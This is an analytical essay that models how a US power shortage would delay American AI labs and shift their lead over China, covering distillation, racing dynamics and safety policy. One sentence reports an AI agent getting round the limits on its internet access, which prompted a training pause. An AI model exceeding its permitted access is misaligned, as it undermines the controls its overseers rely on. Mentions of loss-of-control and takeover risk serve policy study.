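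American and Chinese developers are also looking for sites in some of the same countries. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that file monthly reports. An American developer that can't get enough power at home can still put its chips in Malaysia, where Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres to use eight times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. If power shortages at home led American companies to take up most of that electricity, Chinese developers would have fewer good chips to rent, which would worsen China's chip shortage.

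## Working out who gets there first and how much later

American developers will probably have less compute in 2028 than they planned, and sites abroad will make up only part of the shortfall. That would put China ahead only if the Americans lost more time than Chinese developers need to catch up. A simple model can convert the shortfall into months of delay and compare that with the time China needs. The model is illustrative, its inputs are rough, and nobody has tested it as a forecast.

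### From lost compute to lost time

Suppose the leading US developers plan for their compute to grow g-fold every year, and a power shortage leaves them with a fraction f of what they planned at each date. They still reach every level of compute they wanted, but later. The delay d, in years, is how long growth takes to make up for the missing part:

f × g^d = 1, so d = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If g is 2.5, developers who lose 30 percent of their planned compute (f = 0.7) fall about 4.7 months behind. Those who lose half fall nine months behind, because compute doubles every nine months at this rate.

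The right value of g is uncertain. Epoch AI found in November that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that growth will slow. The table gives the delay in months for a range of losses and growth rates:

| Compute lost | g = 2 | g = 2.5 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
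| 10% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 9.1 | 6.0 |

The leading developers would probably lose 10 to 25 percent of the compute they plan to add by 2028. If their compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that is a delay of 1.4 to 3.8 months. The actual delay would be slightly shorter, because the shortage doesn't affect the chips they already run.

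The formula also assumes that compute keeps growing at the planned rate during the shortage, though from a lower level. A worsening shortage would slow the growth too. With no new power at all, the leading developers' compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and they would need ten months to make up a 25 percent loss. That is unlikely, since the US should still connect tens of gigawatts by 2028. But Morgan Stanley expects the power shortfall to widen into 2029, so growth could plausibly fall to twofold a year, which would make the delay five months. A reasonable range for the leading developers' delay is one to five months.

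### Who arrives first

Start counting from the date when the US would have reached some level of AI with enough power. With the shortage, it arrives d months after that date. Without any American delay, China would have arrived L months after it, where L is the lag. If Chinese developers depend on American models, the American delay also holds them up by c × d months, where c is the dependence. So China arrives after L + c × d months, and it overtakes the US only if:

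d > L ÷ (1 − c)

Someone in the world reaches the goal later than planned by whichever is smaller, d or L + c × d. The next table works through three combinations for a severe shortage that costs the US half its compute, or nine months:

| Lag (L) | Dependence (c) | US arrives after | China arrives after | First | Months the world loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9 | 30 | US | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 | China | 7 |
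| 7 | 0.5 | 9 | 11.5 | US | 9 |

China gets there first only if its lag is short and it doesn't depend on American progress. Even then, the claim that a power shortage affects who gets there first more than when it happens is only partly right, because China arrives two months before the US but seven months later than the US would have with enough power. The claim fits better if the lag is close to zero. If China were one month behind and fully independent, a nine-month American delay would put China eight months ahead and set the date back by only one month.

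A shortage can also shrink the American lead without ending it. In the bottom row, the lead falls from 7 months to 2.5.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers usually measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is today. The model above needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two lags are equal if both countries improve steadily at the same speed, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the Americans have just made a large jump.

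scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analysis from July, estimates both for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score and gives more weight to the harder ones. Kimi K3 performed about as well as American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But on current trends Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April, until late December. That is a forward lag of nearly nine months. A trend line through all the leading Chinese models gives eleven.

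Epoch AI publishes two average lags that are easy to confuse, one for Chinese models and one for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months for open-weight models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap, but OpenAI has also released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

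The four-month estimate may also be too low. The same comparison puts open-weight models 8 index points behind, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two estimates probably differ because scores rise in jumps when new models are released, so an open model can match one from four months ago and still be far behind the newest. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a narrower test, judging from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

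#### What government testers found

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems on one mathematics test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

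Both organisations have an interest in the result. DeepSeek wants customers, and CAISI belongs to a government that sees itself in a race with China. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its figure harder to dismiss, but outsiders can't check its private tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, with those of earlier American models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old Anthropic model on short tasks, and as well as a nearly seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It warns against applying the new result to other abilities, and says the comparison of long attacks is weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

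In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, models tried to turn known browser flaws into full control of a machine. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tries, and the best American models succeeded in about 20.

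#### Evidence that China has nearly caught up

Other analysts think the gap has almost closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI after Kimi K3 beat several American models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

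A gap in percentage points doesn't convert into months. Bloomberg's figure comes from one benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Once most models do well on a test, a small difference in score can hide a large difference on harder work, as CAISI's results show. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular public tests.

Trends on other indexes have been misleading too. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would pass American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, which explains part of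 the difference, but a crossover in 2027 now looks much less likely.

Tom's Hardware also reports an Epoch AI finding that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and says the lag could grow to nine months. These figures compare released models, so they leave out any that companies have only in-house. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release. American companies may also be holding back more than Chinese ones, because their strongest models are more dangerous and face longer safety tests. Six to nine months is a reasonable range for L.

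### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer now known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At 2.5-fold growth, a company with a tenth of the compute needs 30 months to reach its rival's present level:

ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5) = 2.5 years

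Chinese models trail by far less than 30 months, so their developers must get more out of their compute. The Epoch AI essay considers three ways a developer short of compute could do that: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on the output of their models.

#### Better methods

DeepSeek invented a way for models to use less memory and a cheaper way to train them by trial and error, and others now use both. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and larger companies can run more of them and pay more for talent. According to the essay, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The essay argues that companies with little compute are unlikely to out-invent those with a lot.

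#### Copied methods

Copying an advance is faster than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models could learn to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

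A lab that copies others has to wait for something to copy, work out which parts matter and then train its own model. If training takes three months, the lab will be at least three months behind, even if it knows exactly how the original was made on the day of release.

#### Distillation

A developer distils a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which several leading Chinese developers deny. The Epoch AI essay finds that a developer could distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens of output, and that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion from Claude.

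Small models trained this way can come close to their teachers. One with 32 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses for each word) scored 62 percent on a set of hard science questions, against 71.5 percent for R1 itself. A much smaller version, with 1.5 billion, managed only 34 percent. Across a wide range of abilities, the essay's evidence points to a saving of several times the compute, not ten times. One American open model, Olmo 3, beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one of the methods its makers used. A sixfold saving would turn a tenfold compute gap into a gap of 1.7 times, or about seven months:

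ln(10 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.56 years

That is close to the measured lag, but the evidence is too weak to prove that distillation explains it. A different method gives nearly the same number. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. If it falls 60-fold in a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current abilities after about seven months. The 60-fold figure is at the high end of claims, and the estimate leaves out many closed models whose training compute is unknown.

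Distillation may make Chinese models look better than they are. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, another LessWrong post, argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on hacking. Chinese models could therefore be further behind in real work than on tests.

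### Why copying doesn't put China ahead

A Chinese developer that reaches a new level of AI by copying the Americans gets there after them, however long they take. Suppose it can either copy, and arrive seven months after the US does, or work alone with a tenth of the compute, and arrive 30 months after the planned American date. If the US is nine months late, copying gets China there 16 months after the planned date, so it would copy and come second. China would finish first only if the American delay passed 30 months, which would take a loss of more than 90 percent of American compute.

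In that example, c is one for any American delay of less than 23 months. In reality it must be lower, because Chinese developers have their own ideas and can improve a copied model past the original. They might also use a long American delay to try approaches the Americans had ignored. Nobody has measured c, but it is probably above a half if copying and distillation account for most of the difference between 30 months and seven.

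The next table gives the share of their planned compute that the leading American developers would have to lose before China overtook them, if growth stays at 2.5-fold a year:

| Lag | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 7 months | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| 9 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |

None of these is within the 10 to 25 percent that the leading developers are likely to lose. The 26 percent comes close, but it assumes a four-month lag and a China that learns nothing from American models. If American growth were slower, a smaller loss would be enough for China to overtake. At twofold growth, a fully independent China seven months behind would overtake after a loss of 33 percent instead of 41.

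On the best guesses here, a 25 percent loss delays the leading Americans by about four months. Their lead over China, assumed to be seven months, falls to about five months if c is 0.5 and about three if c is zero. In both cases, an American company still builds the same AI first, but later than it would have without the loss.

In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware cites reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these measures and that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If the defences work, China will fall further behind but will also depend less on what the Americans release, so an American delay would hold it up less. For example, if the lag L rose from 7 to 9 months while the dependence c fell from 0.5 to 0.25,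 the American delay China would need to overtake would drop from 14 months to 12. If copying stopped entirely, though, China would be working alone and 30 months behind.

American developers have also moved their compute towards kinds of training that are harder to copy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5 percent of their compute for post-training in early 2024 and will use 55 percent by late 2026. Post-training refines a model after its first training on text, and much of it is learning by trial and error. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited in Epoch AI's essay, thinks developers need to do a lot of that learning themselves and can't get it all from another model's answers.

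### Pooling compute and better Chinese chips

China could shorten its lag without copying by giving one project most of the country's compute. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the government does this, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of its Chinese rival. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the lag would be five to nine months, and c could be close to zero.

When two developers differ only in compute, the growth rate drops out of the comparison. If the leading American has R times the compute of the Chinese project, China overtakes when:

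f < 1 ÷ R

With R at 1.5, the US developer would have to lose a third of its compute, or half with R at 2. A third is within the range for the whole American industry, but more than the leading developers are likely to lose. So if electricity decides the race in the next few years, it will probably be because China has pooled its chips.

The scenario's numbers are already old, however. They put China's share of the world's AI compute at 15 percent, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 12 percent for late 2027, but it is probably lower by now. If China had 5 percent and pooled all of it, a leading American company with 15 to 20 percent would have three or four times as much. China would be 14 to 18 months behind, and the American company would have to lose at least two-thirds of its compute before China got ahead.

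China hasn't pooled its compute. The Straits Times article mentions more than 1,100 large language models on the Chinese market and a price war between their makers. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's compute. Pooling would mean taking chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and others that use them to serve customers, and getting different makes of chips in many places to work on one project. Washington could respond by pooling American compute, and it would have more to pool.

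Over a longer period, better Chinese chips would help China more than pooling its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks that, with loose enforcement of export controls, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement would keep a strong lead until 2035 or later. If a pooled Chinese project had five-sixths of the American leader's compute, a 17 percent loss of the leader's compute would put China ahead. An American power shortage in the 2030s would therefore threaten the US lead more than the same shortage in 2028.

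Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said earlier this year that the gap between the two countries may be widening. According to Epoch AI's essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

### How the leading developers could shorten the delay

Most of a developer's compute goes to either research and training or running models for customers. A company short of power can protect research and training by cutting the compute it uses for customers. Suppose it planned to use 60 percent of its compute for research and training and 40 percent for customers, then lost a quarter of the total. It could keep the full 60 percent for research and training and cut the customers' share from 40 to 15 percent of the planned total. Its next model would face almost no delay, but the company would serve customers with a little over a third of the compute it had planned.

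Serving fewer customers to protect research would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so companies can already sell everything they can run, and this revenue pays for the next round of chips. A company would probably raise prices and cut research a little instead of protecting it completely. Serving fewer customers, or keeping the best model in-house, would also give Chinese developers less to distil.

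The leaders can also take compute from others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they had 25 of 100 units and a shortage cut the total to 75, they could keep all 25 while everyone else fell from 75 to 50. Taking compute from others gets harder as their share grows. Google, which has much of the remaining compute, competes with them and has little reason to give it up.

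Better software could replace some of the missing compute. If improved methods also tripled what a given amount of compute can do each year, the growth factor in the delay formula would rise from 2.5 to 7.5, and a 25 percent loss of compute would cause a delay of under two months instead of nearly four. But developing better methods requires experiments, which a power shortage would also cut. If software progress slowed as much as compute did, the delay would return to nearly four months.

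People who study AI timelines disagree strongly about how much AI software can improve without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, faster and faster, with no new hardware. If that happens, a power shortage would hardly slow whoever started the loop. The lead at that point would matter much more than today's lead of a few months, and American companies can run more copies of their best models on research than Chinese companies can. Epoch AI's essay gives this as a reason the gap in abilities could widen even if the gap in compute doesn't.

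### What the delay does to dates

If a shortage delays the leading developers by one to five months, a level of AI previously expected in January 2029 would arrive between February and June 2029. That delay is small compared with the range of forecasts for such AI, which run from 2027 to the 2030s or later. A shortage that lasted into the 2030s would cause a longer delay, because when compute grows slowly for several years, each level of AI is delayed by more than the one before.

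AI companies have also chosen to delay their own work. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. Testers had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, when Epoch AI published a comparison that included it. So the September pause delayed OpenAI's releases by less than eight weeks, though the company may have trained much of that model beforehand.

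The same formula can be used to express a pause as an equivalent loss of compute. A complete stop of two weeks delays a developer as much as permanently losing 3.5 percent of its compute, and a stop of eight weeks as much as losing 13 percent. The pauses of 2026 therefore delayed OpenAI about as much as a mild power shortage would. They delayed the frontier as a whole less, because other companies carried on. But a 25 percent loss of compute and an eight-week stop across the industry would together cause a delay of about 5.6 months, not far short of the seven-month lag.

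Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that democracies can slow AI development by no more than the American lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian quotes this in an essay sceptical of most claims about China's advantages, including electricity. In the model, Amodei's limit is L, which is right only if c is zero. If Chinese developers depend on American models for half their progress, the limit is twice the lead. With a seven-month lead, American companies could then be delayed by 14 months, through lack of power or by choice, before China overtook them.

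## How belief in a power gap affects the race

A power shortage would probably shorten the American lead over China by a few months without ending it. But many companies and governments expect worse, and their expectations can change policy, and perhaps how careful developers are, even if the shortage turns out to be mild.

### What companies and officials want

In the October 2025 letter that made the "electron gap" famous, OpenAI asked the White House for faster permits, and for tax credits, grants and loans to expand the manufacture of AI servers and grid equipment. In July Anthropic had asked for permission to build data centres on federal land, shorter environmental reviews and federal help with power lines. The same month, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, in which officials complained that American generating capacity had stagnated while China built out its grid,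 and promised quicker permits for data centres and power plants.

These measures address the shortage, but federal officials can't supply more turbine crews, and state regulators and local councils control many of the delays. Voters are another obstacle. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now works on AI regulation, said in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* that polls show 70 to 90 percent of Americans are sceptical of AI. He doubts voters will pay for a bigger grid to serve companies that say they will take people's jobs. According to Beijing Review, data centres became a hot issue in the November midterm elections.

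People also use this rivalry to argue against regulating AI. The day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Carson thinks the race is the strongest argument anyone can make against reasonable rules, and compares it to the claim that America shouldn't cut its emissions unless China does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might one day tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

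An electricity shortage is a good reason to approve power plants, but it does little to justify testing AI models less, since testing a model and publishing a safety policy use very little power. Carson expects energy to be the main limit on American AI and still wants rules.

### Both sides of the chip debate

People on both sides of the argument over selling chips to China can cite its electricity supply. Those who favour sales can argue that China will succeed anyway, so export controls only cost American companies money. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society essay on the race, adds that the controls push China to develop its own chips faster. He would limit the controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction.

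Opponents of chip sales to China reply that the country lacks only chips, so it could use every chip it bought immediately. The evidence on Huawei supports them, because all the chips it makes in 2026 need only about 3 GW of power.

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, cites Institute for Progress estimates that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Direct sales to China of a chip that officials were considering exporting in 2025 would have cut the advantage to about 2 times. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap takes 30 months to close and a twofold gap takes nine. Beijing's reluctance to accept Nvidia's H200s has so far prevented most of the loss of America's advantage.

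### Anthropic's two scenarios

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies to arrive by 2028, and describes two versions of that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government uses them for repression and hacking while its companies win customers abroad with cheap services.

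Anthropic asks the US government for three things:

- stricter export controls and more money to enforce them, including against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad
- action against the distillation of American models
- support for exports of American AI

Anthropic doesn't ask for more electricity, even though its 2025 proposals were mostly about power. It lists "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths, but thinks Chinese developers have too little compute and money to compete. The government has since acted on one of Anthropic's requests, with the November rule on renting chips abroad.

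The safety argument for a large American lead is that a close race would press companies to release models sooner and with less testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if America were far ahead.

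Anthropic competes with these Chinese developers, so it would profit from the measures it wants. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. Ding thinks new technologies take decades to change armies and economies. If so, a short lead would matter less and the long-term drawbacks of export controls would matter more. He also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer.

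### A model of racing and risk

The standard theory of why close races are dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

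score = capability − safety

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as:

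s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, its safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The table uses their formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1.

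| Chance of disaster | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The US and China are closest to the bottom row, because researchers compare their AI models within days of release and count their data centres from satellite images. The model assumes the teams know the true lead, but real developers can only act on the lead they believe they have. If American executives think China's electricity is closing the gap faster than it is, they will take the risks they would take with a smaller lead. Exaggerating the power gap could therefore make AI less safe even if there is no shortage.

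Ding supports his doubt with another of the model's results. When teams know only their own capabilities, more teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners. But that result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, a bigger lead never makes the leader less safe.

The formula does support a different objection. Safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a policy that raises both may leave the leader no safer. If export controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would still be 0.4. Ding thinks tighter controls will make cooperation with China harder, though he accepts that the tradeoff might be worth it.

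Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people race this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game played by 338 participants in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps for more money and a growing chance of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also chose it more often, but this effect was weaker and statistically significant only in analyses that included each player's first choice. Both patterns come from analyses done after the study's preregistered predictions failed, and the players were not running AI companies, so the support for the theory is modest.

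### What a shortage does to the time for safety work

A shortage gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it can shorten the lead, which is time the leader could spend on precautions without being overtaken. The best guesses so far are that a 25 percent loss of compute would give researchers about four more months but cut the American lead from seven months to between three and five. If the shortage slowed every leading developer in the world equally, researchers would still gain about four months and the lead would stay the same.

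*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate the value of the extra time. Gan models a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not estimates. The danger falls as safety knowledge grows, but about three-quarters of it comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

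In this model, halving the compute for research lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22. By the same formula, losing 25 percent adds less than two months, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 71 percent at best. Even that overstates the benefit, because the model assumes that safety research depends on its share of the compute rather than the amount, so a shortage doesn't slow it. A power shortage is therefore a poor safety measure, and a worse one if it also narrows the lead.

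In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a large lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety and that a tight race would be the most dangerous. His argument only works if the leader uses its lead for safety rather than to build an even more capable model.

### What safety measures cost

Alexander argues that safety rules would barely affect the American lead. The main American bills require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report serious problems and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that such tests might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would raise the total to about 1 percent of the training cost. He adds another 1 percent for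 rules that might come next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. A tenfold advantage in compute would then fall to about 9.8-fold.

At 2.5-fold annual growth, a 2 percent loss delays a developer by about eight days. By the same measure, selling China the chips under discussion in 2025 would have shortened the American lead by 21 months. Alexander therefore calls people who oppose safety rules but support chip sales inconsistent, and the figures support him.

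Alexander's figure leaves out the expensive proposals. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that some safety advocates want to limit training runs to the compute used for the last generation of models, which would hold companies back more each year as they bought more chips. Alexander concedes that if ten measures each added 10 percent to training costs, the delay of about a year could decide a close race. So he is right about the rules that legislators have proposed, but his argument doesn't extend to a long pause, which he says most of its supporters want both countries to observe. He also expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s, after which the United States would have less room to slow down.

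Some safety measures might help America stay ahead. Rules that make companies protect their models from escaping or being stolen also hinder Chinese spies, and location checks on chips would make smuggling easier to detect.

### Whether anyone can win

Graylin questions whether there is anything to race for. He thinks AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the advantage goes to the country that uses them most widely, and China is concentrating on that. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, while most of the evidence suggests six to nine, but his argument doesn't depend on his estimate.

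He compares the contest to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his view, America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, such as factory automation and cheap models for developing countries. He would have both countries concentrate on hares for now and pursue the stag together later. He also thinks sensible rules wouldn't slow America down, since China regulates its AI industry heavily.

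Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that no country won a lasting lead in electricity, which every developed country now has. He thinks the same applies to AI only if it is an ordinary transformative technology. If AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, a lead of a few months could grow into a large one, and the race would have a winner.

Nobody yet knows which of these is right, but what people believe affects the race in the meantime. In Gan's model, most of the pressure to hurry comes from the prize for arriving first. Removing that prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between companies that race and companies that follow a common rule, or 69 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. Leaders who believed Graylin would have less reason to take risks, even if he were wrong. But if he were wrong and only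 one side believed him, that side could lose badly.

### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their speed, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. Trump disagreed, saying the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

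On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains just as much from hurrying. In his model, even requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 54 percent. A common limit on research lowers the risk to 4 percent, but the takeoff then lasts 69 months. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

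Three American companies could not stretch a takeoff over 69 months while China carried on. Adding the whole American lead of about seven months to Gan's 18-month takeoff would cut the risk to 55 percent at best. China's dependence on American models might double the time available. A power shortage would shorten this time, because the US can't use any lead it loses for lack of electricity to slow down deliberately. To go much slower, the US would need China's agreement.

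### The talks with China

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they couldn't settle on a name for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both governments set the next round for November. Their statements cover exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and reporting accidents, but don't commit either government to a limit.

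Even the planned US-China AI incident channel still needs reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones to pass on. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows. He says cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

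#### Would China accept limits?

China's shortage of chips gives it a reason to accept some limits, such as a cap on how capable models may become, which would bind American developers first and let Chinese ones catch up. Alexander describes China's strategy as a ten-year effort to make its own chips while using slightly weaker models in factories, robots and weapons. A government following that plan would lose little by postponing superintelligence. Beijing's refusal of most H200s also suggests it is in no great hurry.

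A limit on chips or data centres could instead lock in the American lead. A limit set in gigawatts would be especially bad for China, because its chips do less computing per watt and it would be giving up its advantage in power supply, the one it is proudest of.

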